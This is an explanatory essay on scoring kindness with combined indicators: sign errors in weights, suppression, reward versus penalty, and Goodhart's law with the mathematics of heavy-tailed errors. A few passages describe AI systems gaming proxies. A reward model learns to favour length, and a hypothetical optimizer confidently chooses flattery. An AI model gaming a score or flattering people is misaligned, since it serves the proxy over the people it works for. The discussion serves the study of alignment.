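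In 1959 Donald Campbell, who later formulated Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske added the requirement that two different ways of measuring one trait should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with measures of other traits taken in the same way. If a kindness questionnaire correlates more strongly with a cheerfulness questionnaire than with friends' reports of kindness, it may mostly be measuring how favourably people describe themselves.

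Indicators can also relate to a construct in two opposite ways, which Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox distinguish in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991). Reflective indicators are effects of the trait. Formative indicators make up the thing being measured. In simplified form:

reflective: indicator = a × trait + other influences

formative: construct = weighted sum of the indicators

If kindness is a trait that makes people say kind words, then kind words are a reflective indicator. When Ana gives ten extra compliments to raise her score, the increase comes from the "other influences" on the indicator, and her kindness doesn't change. The Human Development Index is closer to a formative indicator. If a country actually keeps its children in school longer, this raises its development as the index defines it, whatever the government's motive. The index may still define development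 badly or set the wrong trade-off rates. A government can also raise its score without more schooling by falsifying school records, which are only signs of schooling.

Whether a favour is a reflective or a formative indicator depends on the target value. If a town wants sick residents to reach hospital, it can count completed journeys. A driver who only wants the prize still gets his neighbour there, so the journey is a formative indicator, part of what the town cares about. Parents choosing someone to look after a small child want to know how that person will behave when nobody is scoring them. For them a favour is a reflective indicator, evidence of character, and a favour done for the prize is poor evidence. McDowell's condition about motive therefore matters a great deal to the parents but very little to the town. Saying only that a score is "for kindness" leaves unclear which of these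 two purposes it serves.

### How well measures of kindness agree

Researchers usually measure kindness, or prosocial behaviour more broadly, by asking people about themselves, asking others about them, or watching what they do. The Self-Report Altruism Scale, which J. Philippe Rushton, Roland Chrisjohn and G. Cynthia Fekken published in 1981, uses the first method. People report how often they have done each of 20 acts, such as giving directions to a stranger or donating blood, and their answers are added with equal weight. When acquaintances rated the same people on the scale, their scores correlated with the self-reports at about .35.

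Rushton and his colleagues also went back to a study by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of American schoolchildren behavioural tests of character in the 1920s. The tests of altruism correlated with one another at only about .20 on average. But the combined score on five tests correlated at .61 with the children's reputation for altruism among teachers and classmates, whose judgements correlated with each other at .80.

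Adding works here for the reason it worked in Dawes's studies. A single act depends on mood, opportunity and luck, and these partly cancel when researchers add several acts together. If individual tests correlate at .20, a standard formula predicts that two batteries of five such tests would correlate at about .56:

(5 × .20) / (1 + 4 × .20) = .56

Teachers and classmates watched the same children in the same school and could pass on each other's opinions, so some of their .80 agreement may reflect gossip rather than independent judgment.

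Economic games give researchers a more controlled measure. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Isabel Thielmann, Giuliana Spadaro and Daniel Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of six such games and compared behaviour in them with 51 personality traits. The average correlations ran from −.18 to .26, so even the best single trait accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how people played. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) tested the games against helping outside the laboratory and found that they explained poorly both what the same participants did in the field and what they said they had done in the past.

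Some of this disagreement is noise. One decision about a small sum is weak evidence of anyone's character, as was any one of Hartshorne and May's tests. But the methods may also measure different things. Anne Böckler, Anita Tusche and Tania Singer (2016), in *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, gave the same people a range of games, tasks and questionnaires and looked for groups of measures that rose and fell together. They found four, which they interpreted as altruistic giving, enforcing norms, strategic generosity and self-reported prosociality. Averaging more measures reduces noise, but the average still combines four different things. A researcher who adds them together has to decide how much strategic generosity makes up for a lack of altruistic giving.

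## Why can a positive or negative weight point the wrong way?

People who combine indicators of kindness usually assume they know which ones count for a person, such as favours, and which count against, such as harsh words. Dawes's random weights predicted well, but he had fixed their signs in advance. With kindness, a sign can be wrong even when the person who chose it had plenty of data.

### The same act in different settings

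Some harsh words are cruel, and others are what a friend needs to hear. Suppose that a gratuitous one does 4 units of harm and a needed one does 6 units of good. If h is the share of harsh words that are needed, the average worth of a harsh word is:

(1 − h) × (−4) + h × 6 = −4 + 10h

The average changes sign at h = 0.4. Among strangers, perhaps one harsh word in ten is needed, so the average is −3. Among close friends it may be six in ten, so the average is +2. A scorer who applied the strangers' weight of −3 to close friends would be wrong by an average of 5 units per harsh word, and she would mark down the friends whose frankness did the most good.

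Pooling the two groups doesn't solve this. If four fifths of the harsh words in her data are between strangers, h is 0.2 overall and the weight is −2, which still has the wrong sign for friends. A separate weight for friends would be right on average but give 2 points to a friend's gratuitous insult.

The particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks this is true of reasons in general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defines the holism of reasons as the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. His first example is about color rather than morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The drug reverses the direction of the evidence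 rather than outweighing it.

Dancy gives similar examples about conduct. Illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour when someone wants to protest against an intrusive law. Wiping a person's brow is considerate, but Dancy sees no reason to wipe a torturer's brow while he works. He thinks experienced judges know the range of differences a feature like cruelty can make, much as English speakers know the many uses of "and" even though no one core meaning covers them all.

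Context can also change the strength of a reason without changing its direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on the debate gives the example of a funny remark. An appreciative audience lets the humour count as a reason for making the remark, an overly sombre mood makes it count for more, and offensiveness may cancel it altogether. A weighted sum would need a different weight for humour in each case.

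A scorer without data might set a weight by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to compare killing with letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels judges the two men equally bad and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

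According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that this kind of inference assumes an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of each factor. Without that assumption, a factor need not make the same difference in every pair of cases. Someone could describe another pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If one pair were enough to show whether killing is worse, the two pairs together would prove both that it is and that it is not.

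Kagan also asks why the factors should be added and not, for example, multiplied. Suppose a plan's worth were the planner's intention times her skill, with a kind intention counting as +1 and a cruel one as −1. More skill would then make a kind plan better and a cruel plan worse, so neither a positive nor a negative weight on skill would be right for both. The harsh words have the same problem. Comparing two weeks that differ only by one gratuitous insult suggests a weight of −4, while comparing two that differ only by one needed warning suggests +6. Both comparisons are fair, but neither gives the right weight for harsh words in general.

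As with the apology after a quarrel, sometimes no weights work at all. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives a short proof, using John Horty's example of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat alone and rain alone are both reasons to stay in, but rain makes heat easier to bear. The proof applies equally to a warning. Suppose it is kind to warn a friend who is in danger and kind to keep quiet when he isn't, while the other two combinations are unkind. Write +1 for "warned" and −1 for "kept quiet", and +1 for "in danger" and −1 for "safe", with weights a and b. If a negative total means unkind, the unkind combinations require:

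a − b < 0 (a warning to a safe friend)

−a + b < 0 (silence towards a friend in danger)

Adding the two lines gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

### The reply from defenders of constant reasons

Many philosophers hold that a moral reason always counts in the same direction and that Dancy's examples misdescribe the reasons involved. One way to defend this view is to build the exceptions into the reason. A promise extracted by threats may give no reason to keep it, so the defender says the real reason is that someone promised freely. If the promise was to do something immoral, the defender adds another condition. Dancy replies that the result is no longer a reason, because the absence of threats doesn't itself count in favour of keeping the promise and only allows the promise to count.

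Another defence is that variable reasons depend on a core of constant ones. W. D. Ross's list of basic duties includes keeping promises and not causing harm, and Roger Crisp proposes that generosity, honesty and justice always count in an act's favour. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity discusses an intermediate position, on which only some considerations change direction.

This defence fits the harsh words. Causing pain may always count 4 against, while giving a warning that someone needs always counts 10 in favour. A needed harsh word then comes to +6 and a gratuitous one to −4, the same totals as before, and neither reason has changed its sign. But someone who counts only harsh words will still find an average of −4 + 10h, because she doesn't separate the needed ones from the gratuitous ones. Even if the defenders are right about reasons, her weight would still have the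 wrong sign among close friends.

G. E. Moore offered another way to describe such cases. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of what he called an organic whole "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. Awareness of a beautiful object seemed to him very valuable, even though the object has little value if nobody sees it and awareness alone may have none. He thought it doubtful but possible that adding something bad could make a good whole better.

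Moore held that a part has the same intrinsic value (its value in itself) wherever it occurs, and that any extra value belongs to the whole. He also thought it ordinary for a means to have good effects in some circumstances and bad effects in others. A harsh word that gets a friend to stop gambling is a means, so it would not have surprised him that harsh words can help in one case and harm in another. This doesn't depend on his more controversial claim about wholes.

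Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that philosophers have made too much of whether values add up. He discusses a view inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when she is vicious. Adding a fixed value for happiness to a fixed value for virtue cannot express this. Brown shows that the values do add up if the parts don't overlap, and his parts include statements such as "if she is virtuous, she is happy". With parts like these, requiring values to add up places almost no limit on how anyone may value the whole situation.

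That is a good answer to philosophers who think Kant's view is incompatible with adding up values, but it doesn't help a scorer much. To use Brown's parts, she would have to know about the person's virtue and happiness together.

### When indicators overlap

A regression can give a negative weight to an indicator that goes with kindness. Suppose researchers have a trusted measure of kindness for a group of people and standardise all their figures. Let r₁ be the correlation of kindness with favours, r₂ its correlation with kind words, and r₁₂ the correlation between favours and kind words. The best-fitting weight on kind words is:

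w₂ = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁ × r₁₂ is the correlation that kind words would have with kindness if their only link to it were that they accompany favours. If r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.3 and r₁₂ = 0.7, the product is 0.42. The actual correlation is only 0.3, so the weight is −0.12 / 0.51, or about −0.24. If r₁₂ is 0.4 and nothing else changes, the weight is about +0.07. The sign changes when r₁₂ equals r₂/r₁, which is 0.5 here.

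Sociability could explain the negative weight on kind words. Sociable people do more favours and say many more kind words, whether or not they are especially kind. If two people do the same number of favours, the one who says more kind words is probably more sociable, so her favours are weaker evidence of kindness. The negative weight corrects for this. Statisticians call this suppression, because one indicator cancels out an irrelevant part of another.

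For prediction in this group, the negative weight is correct. Favours alone correlate with kindness at .60. Adding kind words with their fitted weight raises this to .62, while giving the two indicators equal positive weights lowers it to .49. But the weight would be a bad guide to behaviour. The figures don't imply that saying a kind word makes anyone less kind, and a person who withheld kind words to protect her score would gain points without doing any good. The weight may also not suit another group. In a workplace where sociable people did no more favours than anyone else, r₁₂ could easily fall below 0.5.

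Simpson's paradox is a similar reversal in counts of people. Suppose researchers ask the friends of 200 people whether each person is kind, and record which of the 200 refused a request that month. Kind people get more requests, so they have more chances to refuse.

| | Refused at least once | Never refused |
|---|---|---|
| Often asked for help | 56 of 80 kind (70%) | 16 of 20 kind (80%) |
| Rarely asked for help | 4 of 20 kind (20%) | 24 of 80 kind (30%) |
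| Everyone | 60 of 100 kind (60%) | 40 of 100 kind (40%) |

In both groups, the people who refused are less often kind than those who didn't. In the combined data, they are more often kind, because most of them belong to the group that people often ask for help. A score fitted to the bottom row would reward refusals, while one fitted to the rows above would penalise them.

Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, describe all three as one "reversal paradox", in which an association between two variables can shrink, grow or change direction when researchers hold another variable fixed. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, agree that Simpson's paradox and suppression are linked but exclude Lord's paradox, a puzzle about comparing groups that started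 from different levels.

For someone choosing a weight, the classification matters less than which of the two signs to use. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, argues that statistics alone cannot decide this, because the choice depends on what causes what. Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), in *Response to* Nickerson and Brown, also think the context has to settle it, which takes causal thinking. If people get requests for reasons unrelated to their past refusals, it makes sense to compare people who get similar numbers of requests. But if refusing puts others off asking, the number of requests is partly a result of refusals, and holding it fixed hides part of the effect of refusing.

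### Too much of a good sign

A weight can have the right sign for small amounts and the wrong one for large amounts. Suppose that x compliments a week are worth this much to a friend:

4x − 0.2x²

The total peaks at 20 units with the tenth compliment. By the twentieth it is back to zero, because the friend has stopped believing them, and 25 compliments do 25 units of harm.

If the people in a study give zero to six compliments, spread evenly over that range, the best straight line through the results has a slope of +2.8. A scorer would reasonably use that slope as her weight. When someone then goes from 10 compliments to 25, the score rises by 42 while the real value falls by 45. A study spread evenly over 0 to 20 compliments would find a slope of zero, and she might drop compliments from the score even though they do a lot of good at first and a lot of harm later.

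*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a broader version of this failure, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes choices beyond the range where the proxy tracked the goal, and things behave very differently there. The problem doesn't arise with typical choices, so people may not notice it until someone tries hard to raise the score. The change can also be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

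This kind of wrong sign is the simplest to fix, provided the researchers have data from the whole range. They can use a curved function that rises up to 10 compliments and then falls. A cap at 10 is cruder because it stops rewarding extra compliments but doesn't penalize them. Both methods require knowing where the peak is, which may be only three compliments for a shy friend.

### Signs that don't cause what they indicate

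Suppose long answers are usually better than short ones because informative answers take more words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this example to explain what can go wrong with a reward model, a trained model whose scores people use to train an AI system. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers with high scores then produces longer answers that are no better, because informativeness caused both the length and the quality.

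Extra length can also make answers worse. Suppose each fact in an answer adds 3 units of quality and takes 20 words, while every word lowers quality by 0.05 units. If answers consist only of facts, each extra 20 words raises quality by a net 2 units, or 0.1 per word. But 100 words of padding would lower quality by 5 units, while a score with a weight of +0.1 per word would rise by 10.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism causal Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it as a case where the proxy and the goal are related, but not because the proxy causes the goal, so intervening on one may not affect the other.

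The same mistake can lead a scorer to penalise something useful. People who often hurt others have more to apologise for. Suppose each hurt costs 5 units, each apology restores 2, and everyone apologises for half the hurts they cause. Someone who apologises three times in a month has hurt people six times, so her total is −24. Someone who never apologises has hurt nobody, so his total is zero. A regression on apologies alone would therefore give each apology a weight of −8, even though one more apology for the same hurts would add 2 units. If the first person stopped apologising to improve her score, it would rise by 24 points while her real total fell from −24 to −30.

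Researchers could use an experiment to find the right sign for a weight. They could ask a randomly chosen half of a group to apologise more often, then use a separate measure to compare how the people around each half fared. The result would hold only for the setting and the range of apology rates they tested. Apologies made on request might also do less good than spontaneous ones.

### Rewards and penalties

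Even when a sign is right, rewarding good conduct can have different effects from penalising its absence, though the two methods can produce the same ranking. If everyone gets ten requests and Ben grants eight, a point for each request granted gives him 8, and a one-point penalty for each refusal gives him −2. Each person's two scores differ by 10, so both methods rank people identically.

The reward and the penalty stop being equivalent when people can affect how many requests they get. If Ben makes himself hard to find, gets only five requests and grants four, his reward falls from 8 to 4, but his penalty also falls, from 2 to 1. He does best under the penalty if he gets no requests, but he can do well under the reward by having friends ask him for trivial things, such as passing the salt.

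Rewarding an indicator therefore encourages people to produce it, whatever it means. Facebook once gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like, which favoured posts that made people angry. A reward can even make a correct positive weight wrong. Suppose close friends say ten harsh words, six of them needed, and a scorer correctly works out that the average one is worth +2. If rewarding each with 2 points prompts ten more that nobody needs, the needed share, h, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the average harsh word is then worth −1.

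Penalising a behaviour gives people a reason to hide it. Someone might lose 4 points for every harsh word an observer hears. If she says five of her ten harsh words in private, her penalty falls from 40 points to 20, and she appears to have improved although she still says all ten. Increasing the penalty gives her more reason to hide the rest. People also want observers to see the behaviour that earns them points, so observers are likely to overcount rewarded behaviour and undercount penalised behaviour.

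Avoiding hard cases is another way to escape a penalty. Ben could stay away from the friend who gambles, and if the score contains only penalties, he could get a perfect score by seeing nobody all week. Surgeons whose death rates are public have a similar reason to turn away the sickest patients. Scoring the share of requests that Ben grants wouldn't prevent this avoidance, because his rate would rise from 80 to 100 per cent if he avoided the two people he would have refused.

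Some of this asymmetry may be justified. Warren Quinn argues that people have a stronger right not to be harmed by others than to have others prevent harm to them, so doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it. On his view, a score could reasonably penalise a cruel remark more heavily than silence when someone needed a warning. But his argument doesn't support ignoring that silence entirely, as a score that counts only harsh words does.

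Penalties work best on conduct that is almost always wrong and hard to hide. If people respond to a penalty for hitting others by doing less of everything that might lead to a fight, that may be what the scorer wants. The gain from avoiding penalties is also limited, since nobody can say fewer than zero harsh words. Under the original kindness score, Ben can gain at most 6 points by removing his penalties, whereas Ana can gain 200 by adding 100 compliments. A mistaken reward can therefore push conduct further in the wrong direction than a mistaken penalty can. But a mistaken penalty can still do serious harm if it keeps Ben silent and his friend loses his savings as a result.

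### Why a wrong sign costs more than a wrong size

Suppose kindness is the sum of two uncorrelated indicators, X and Y, that have equal variance. A score that gives Y half its proper weight still correlates with kindness at .95. Leaving Y out lowers the correlation to .71, and reversing its sign lowers it to zero because the errors on Y cancel everything that X gets right. This supports Wainer's advice to drop an indicator whose direction is unknown. To get the highest correlation on average, a scorer should include Y at full weight only if she is more than about 71 per cent sure of its sign.

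When people try to raise the score, a wrong sign directs part of their effort against the target value. Suppose that among close friends a favour is worth 3 units and a frank word 2, and that the score gives favours the correct weight. Treat a change in conduct as a step of length 1 on a graph, with favours on one axis and frank words on the other. The step that raises the score fastest divides the change in proportion to the weights, so if w is the weight on frank words, the real gain is:

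(3 × 3 + 2 × w) / √(3² + w²)

| Weight on frank words | Real gain from one step |
|---|---|
| +2 (correct) | 3.6 |
| +1 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| +20 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 1.4 |
| −5 | −0.2 |

A weight ten times too large does less harm than one of the correct size with the wrong sign. With a weight of −2, the extra favours still do more good than the lost frankness does harm, but with a weight of −5 the harm is greater, and people who raise their scores make things worse overall.

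A weight with the right sign but the wrong size can also do real damage when one activity takes time from another. Suppose someone can spend an hour either doing one favour worth 12 units of good or giving 30 compliments worth 0.1 units each. If a favour scores 3 points and a compliment scores 2, the hour scores 3 points when spent on the favour and 60 when spent on compliments. Anyone who switches to compliments does 3 units of good instead of 12. The hour still does some good as long as each compliment does. But if each compliment does harm, as when a friend has already had too many, every further hour spent raising the score adds to the harm.

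## Why does selecting for high scores also select for error?

Suppose someone has corrected every weight with the wrong sign or size in a kindness score, so that the score is right on average and its remaining errors are random. If she picks the person with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, even if nobody has tried to raise it. Whether this merely disappoints her or makes the selection useless depends on how common very large errors are.

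### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The week's top scorer for kindness is probably kind, but she probably had a lucky week too.
- **Extremal:** selection goes past the range in which the score worked, as with the 25 compliments in the last section.
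- **Causal:** the person using the proxy intervenes and changes what it is related to. If a head teacher makes every pupil say thank you each morning, the thanks no longer show who is grateful.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. Ana flatters everyone because she wants the prize.

In their model, a regulator cannot observe the goal and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. This selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures also require an intervention, such as the head teacher's or the ones that produced the wrong signs in the last section, and adversarial failures require a second agent.

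The second agent can influence the selection without changing anyone's score. Suppose a school chooses its prefects by kindness score, and talkative pupils score higher than they should. A club that wants its own members as prefects can put forward those who are both loyal and talkative. The selection will then favour loyalty to the club, although loyalty was never an indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this form for Campbell's law.

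*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection is fair, because British money holdings stopped following the old equation after the reform of 1971, whereas in the regressional case the relation between score and value doesn't change. But the regressional effect appears in every imperfect measure, even one that nobody games, and it is the easiest to calculate.

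### How much of a high score is error

Let each person's score be p = v + e, where v is the person's kindness and e is an error. Suppose both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero, and that they are independent. Write σv² and σe² for their variances. The best straight-line prediction of v from p has a slope equal to the covariance of v and p divided by the variance of p. Since the error is unrelated to v, the covariance is just σv², and the variance of p is σv² + σe². With normal distributions the straight line gives the exact average, so:

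average kindness at score p = p × σv² / (σv² + σe²)

If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is error on average. A score of 4 is much more likely to come from two moderately unusual values, a kindness of 2 and an error of 2, than from one extremely unusual value, a kindness of 4 with no error. The height of a standard bell curve at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the relative likelihoods are e⁻⁴ and e⁻⁸, which makes the first combination about 55 times as likely as the second.

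The table shows what happens on average when someone picks the top scorer from a group, with both variances equal to 1.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true kindness | Kindness of the kindest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching harder widens the gap between the winner's score and her kindness, but it also finds kinder people. In every row, the winner is about 71 per cent as kind as the person the scorer could have chosen if kindness were visible. This fraction equals the correlation between score and kindness, and it does so for other variances too.

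Combining indicators helps if their errors are independent. An average of four equally good measures has a quarter of the error variance of a single measure, which raises the correlation to .89 and the kindness of the top scorer among 1,000 to 2.9. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all four share, such as a bias towards sociable people.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional effect, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as apparently the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior knowledge. The two claims are compatible. The formula above is Bayes' rule applied to this case, and anyone who uses it will expect a value of 2.3, not 4.6, from the highest scorer of 1,000. But they can't use it to identify the candidate worth 3.2, because the scores don't contain that information.

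### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so an executive who takes that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though none of the estimates was biased. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, as cited in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Bidders at auctions face a similar "winner's curse", since the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

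The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the rest. If the true values are 1 apart, the disappointment averages 0.54 and the executive picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are 3 apart, it averages 0.07 and she picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The 2006 paper gave these averages as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed.

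The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overoptimistic forecast, not a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. When reliability varies, picking the highest estimate can be a mistake. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the bad five will average about $96, and someone who picks the highest of all ten estimates will choose a bad action about nine times in ten.

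Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate by Bayes' rule before ranking the options. Suppose kindness has an average of 0 and a variance of 4. Ana scores 6 with an error variance of 12, because only one stranger watched her. Ben scores 4 with an error variance of 1, because several people observed him for months. The adjusted scores are 6 × 4/16 = 1.5 for Ana and 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 for Ben, so Ben now ranks above Ana.

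The adjustment requires a prior distribution (how kindness varies before anyone looks at the scores) and the variance of each error. One reader of the LessWrong post complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use. A rough guess may be enough for choosing among three options. According to Arbital, it may not be enough for a search through a huge number of them. If the prior or an error variance is badly wrong for some options, the search will tend to select those options because of the mistake.

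Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. An executive who suffers from the optimizer's curse is at least estimating the right thing, and she eventually finds out what her choice was worth. Yudkowsky was concerned with a goal whose definition is wrong. Suppose people build a machine to do whatever they would call kind, and at first it is unsure what they would say. If it avoided the options it was unsure about, that might protect people for a while. More data would remove the uncertainty, but not the difference between what people call kind and what is kind. If people reliably call flattery kind, a machine that has learned this will be confident that flattery is the right choice.

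A program that keeps adjusting its conduct in whichever direction raises the score is in effect searching through an enormous number of options. It will move toward conduct that scores higher because of errors in the scoring, as well as conduct that scores higher because it is better. It will do this even if it has no intent to deceive and never compares its options one by one.

Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly explained when Goodhart's curse applies. Garrabrant gave a counterexample, the normal-distribution case in the table above. In that case, picking the highest score is the best available strategy, and it selects very kind people. Later theorems show that this result depends on the distribution being normal.

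### When large errors are common

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Wealth is a familiar example, and height is not. Suppose that half of a population is kind, with a value of 1, and half is not, with a value of 0. Each score is the person's value plus an independent error. The error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x³, so one error in eight is above 2 and one in a thousand is above 10. To score above m, a kind person needs an error of more than m − 1, and anyone else needs one of more than m. Once m is at least 2, the share of kind people among those who score above it is:

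m³ / (m³ + (m − 1)³)

The table compares this with normal errors that have the same standard deviation, about 0.87.

| Group selected by score | Kind, heavy-tailed errors | Kind, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Top 56% | 89% | 69% |
| Top 8% | 77% | 91% |
| Top 1.2% | 66% | 97% |
| Top 0.12% | 58% | 99% |
| Top one in a million | 51% | over 99% |

With heavy-tailed errors, mild selection works very well but extreme selection achieves almost nothing. Suppose kindness adds one point to a person's score. To score above 100, a kind person needs an error above 99 and anyone else needs one above 100. These are almost equally common, so a score above 100 is little evidence of kindness. With normal errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last, so a kind person's one-point advantage matters more as the threshold rises. Averaging several scores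 wouldn't remove the problem, because one enormous error among four can still make their average enormous.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and study the correlation between M and G among the top fraction of options by M. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero as selection gets stricter, and strong if it becomes negative.

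Goodhart's law is weak when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. If their variances are equal, the correlation between score and goal drops from .71 in the whole population to .30 in the top 1 per cent and .19 in the top one in a million. Selection still finds better and better options despite this drop, which occurs mainly because the scores within the top group become nearly identical. If the overall correlation is .99, it stays clearly positive until about the top two in 100 billion.

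The outcome is different when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, meaning that its density falls in proportion to x^(−β) for some β above 3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the negative correlation by working out the average measure, among options that scored above m, for those whose goal is g. For large m it is:

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

Among people who score above the threshold, the average score falls as g rises. In the kindness example, where β = 4, kind people who score above 10 average 14.5 and the others average 15. An unkind person needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher minimum also exceed it by more on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between g and the score in the top group can be as low as about −0.5.

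Their rule of thumb from this case is that the smallest fraction anyone should select is about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A correlation of .9 would allow selecting roughly the top half, and one of .99 the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of .99995. But the rule doesn't hold for every heavy-tailed error. If the goal follows a power law too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation in the top group approaches 1, because the most extreme scores then come from extreme values of the goal. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative. In one of their examples, this happened only at around the top one in four million, although the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

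In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about the average goal as the selection threshold rises. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to what it was without any selection. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had left open a puzzle about errors whose logarithm is normal. Their computations suggested that with such errors a bounded goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. These errors meet the first theorem's conditions, so any second rise must be temporary.

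When errors are independent, the worst result in these heavy-tailed cases is that a long search does only as well as a random choice. This is still overoptimization, because stopping earlier gives a better result.

### When the error depends on the value

Independence is often unrealistic, since unkind people may have more reason to flatter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption in two cases. They also change the definitions, so that most of the labels describe what happens to the goal as the threshold on the measure rises:

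- **No Goodhart effect:** measure and goal stay positively correlated, and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the average goal falls to its minimum.

The same case can therefore have a different label in each paper.

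| Case | What happens to the average goal | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

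The newer labels are more useful to someone deciding whether to keep selecting, because she cares about what she gets, not about a correlation within the group she has picked.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's first case has a normal goal and a normal error that may be correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average goal is about:

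m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The proof is a small extension of the regression argument above. The covariance of goal and measure is now a + c, the variance of the measure is a + b + 2c, and the average measure above a high threshold is close to the threshold because normal tails thin out quickly. The slope is therefore (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it is 0.67 when goal and error are independent. It falls to 0.6 when c = 0.5, since error then makes up more of each high score, and rises to 1 when c = −0.5.

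They conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both tails are light, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, the same formula can give a negative slope. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so the highest scorers are the least kind. This could happen if unkind people more than made up for their conduct with compliments. Score and kindness would then be negatively correlated in the whole population too, so anyone with a trusted measure of kindness for a sample of people could discover this before selecting anybody.

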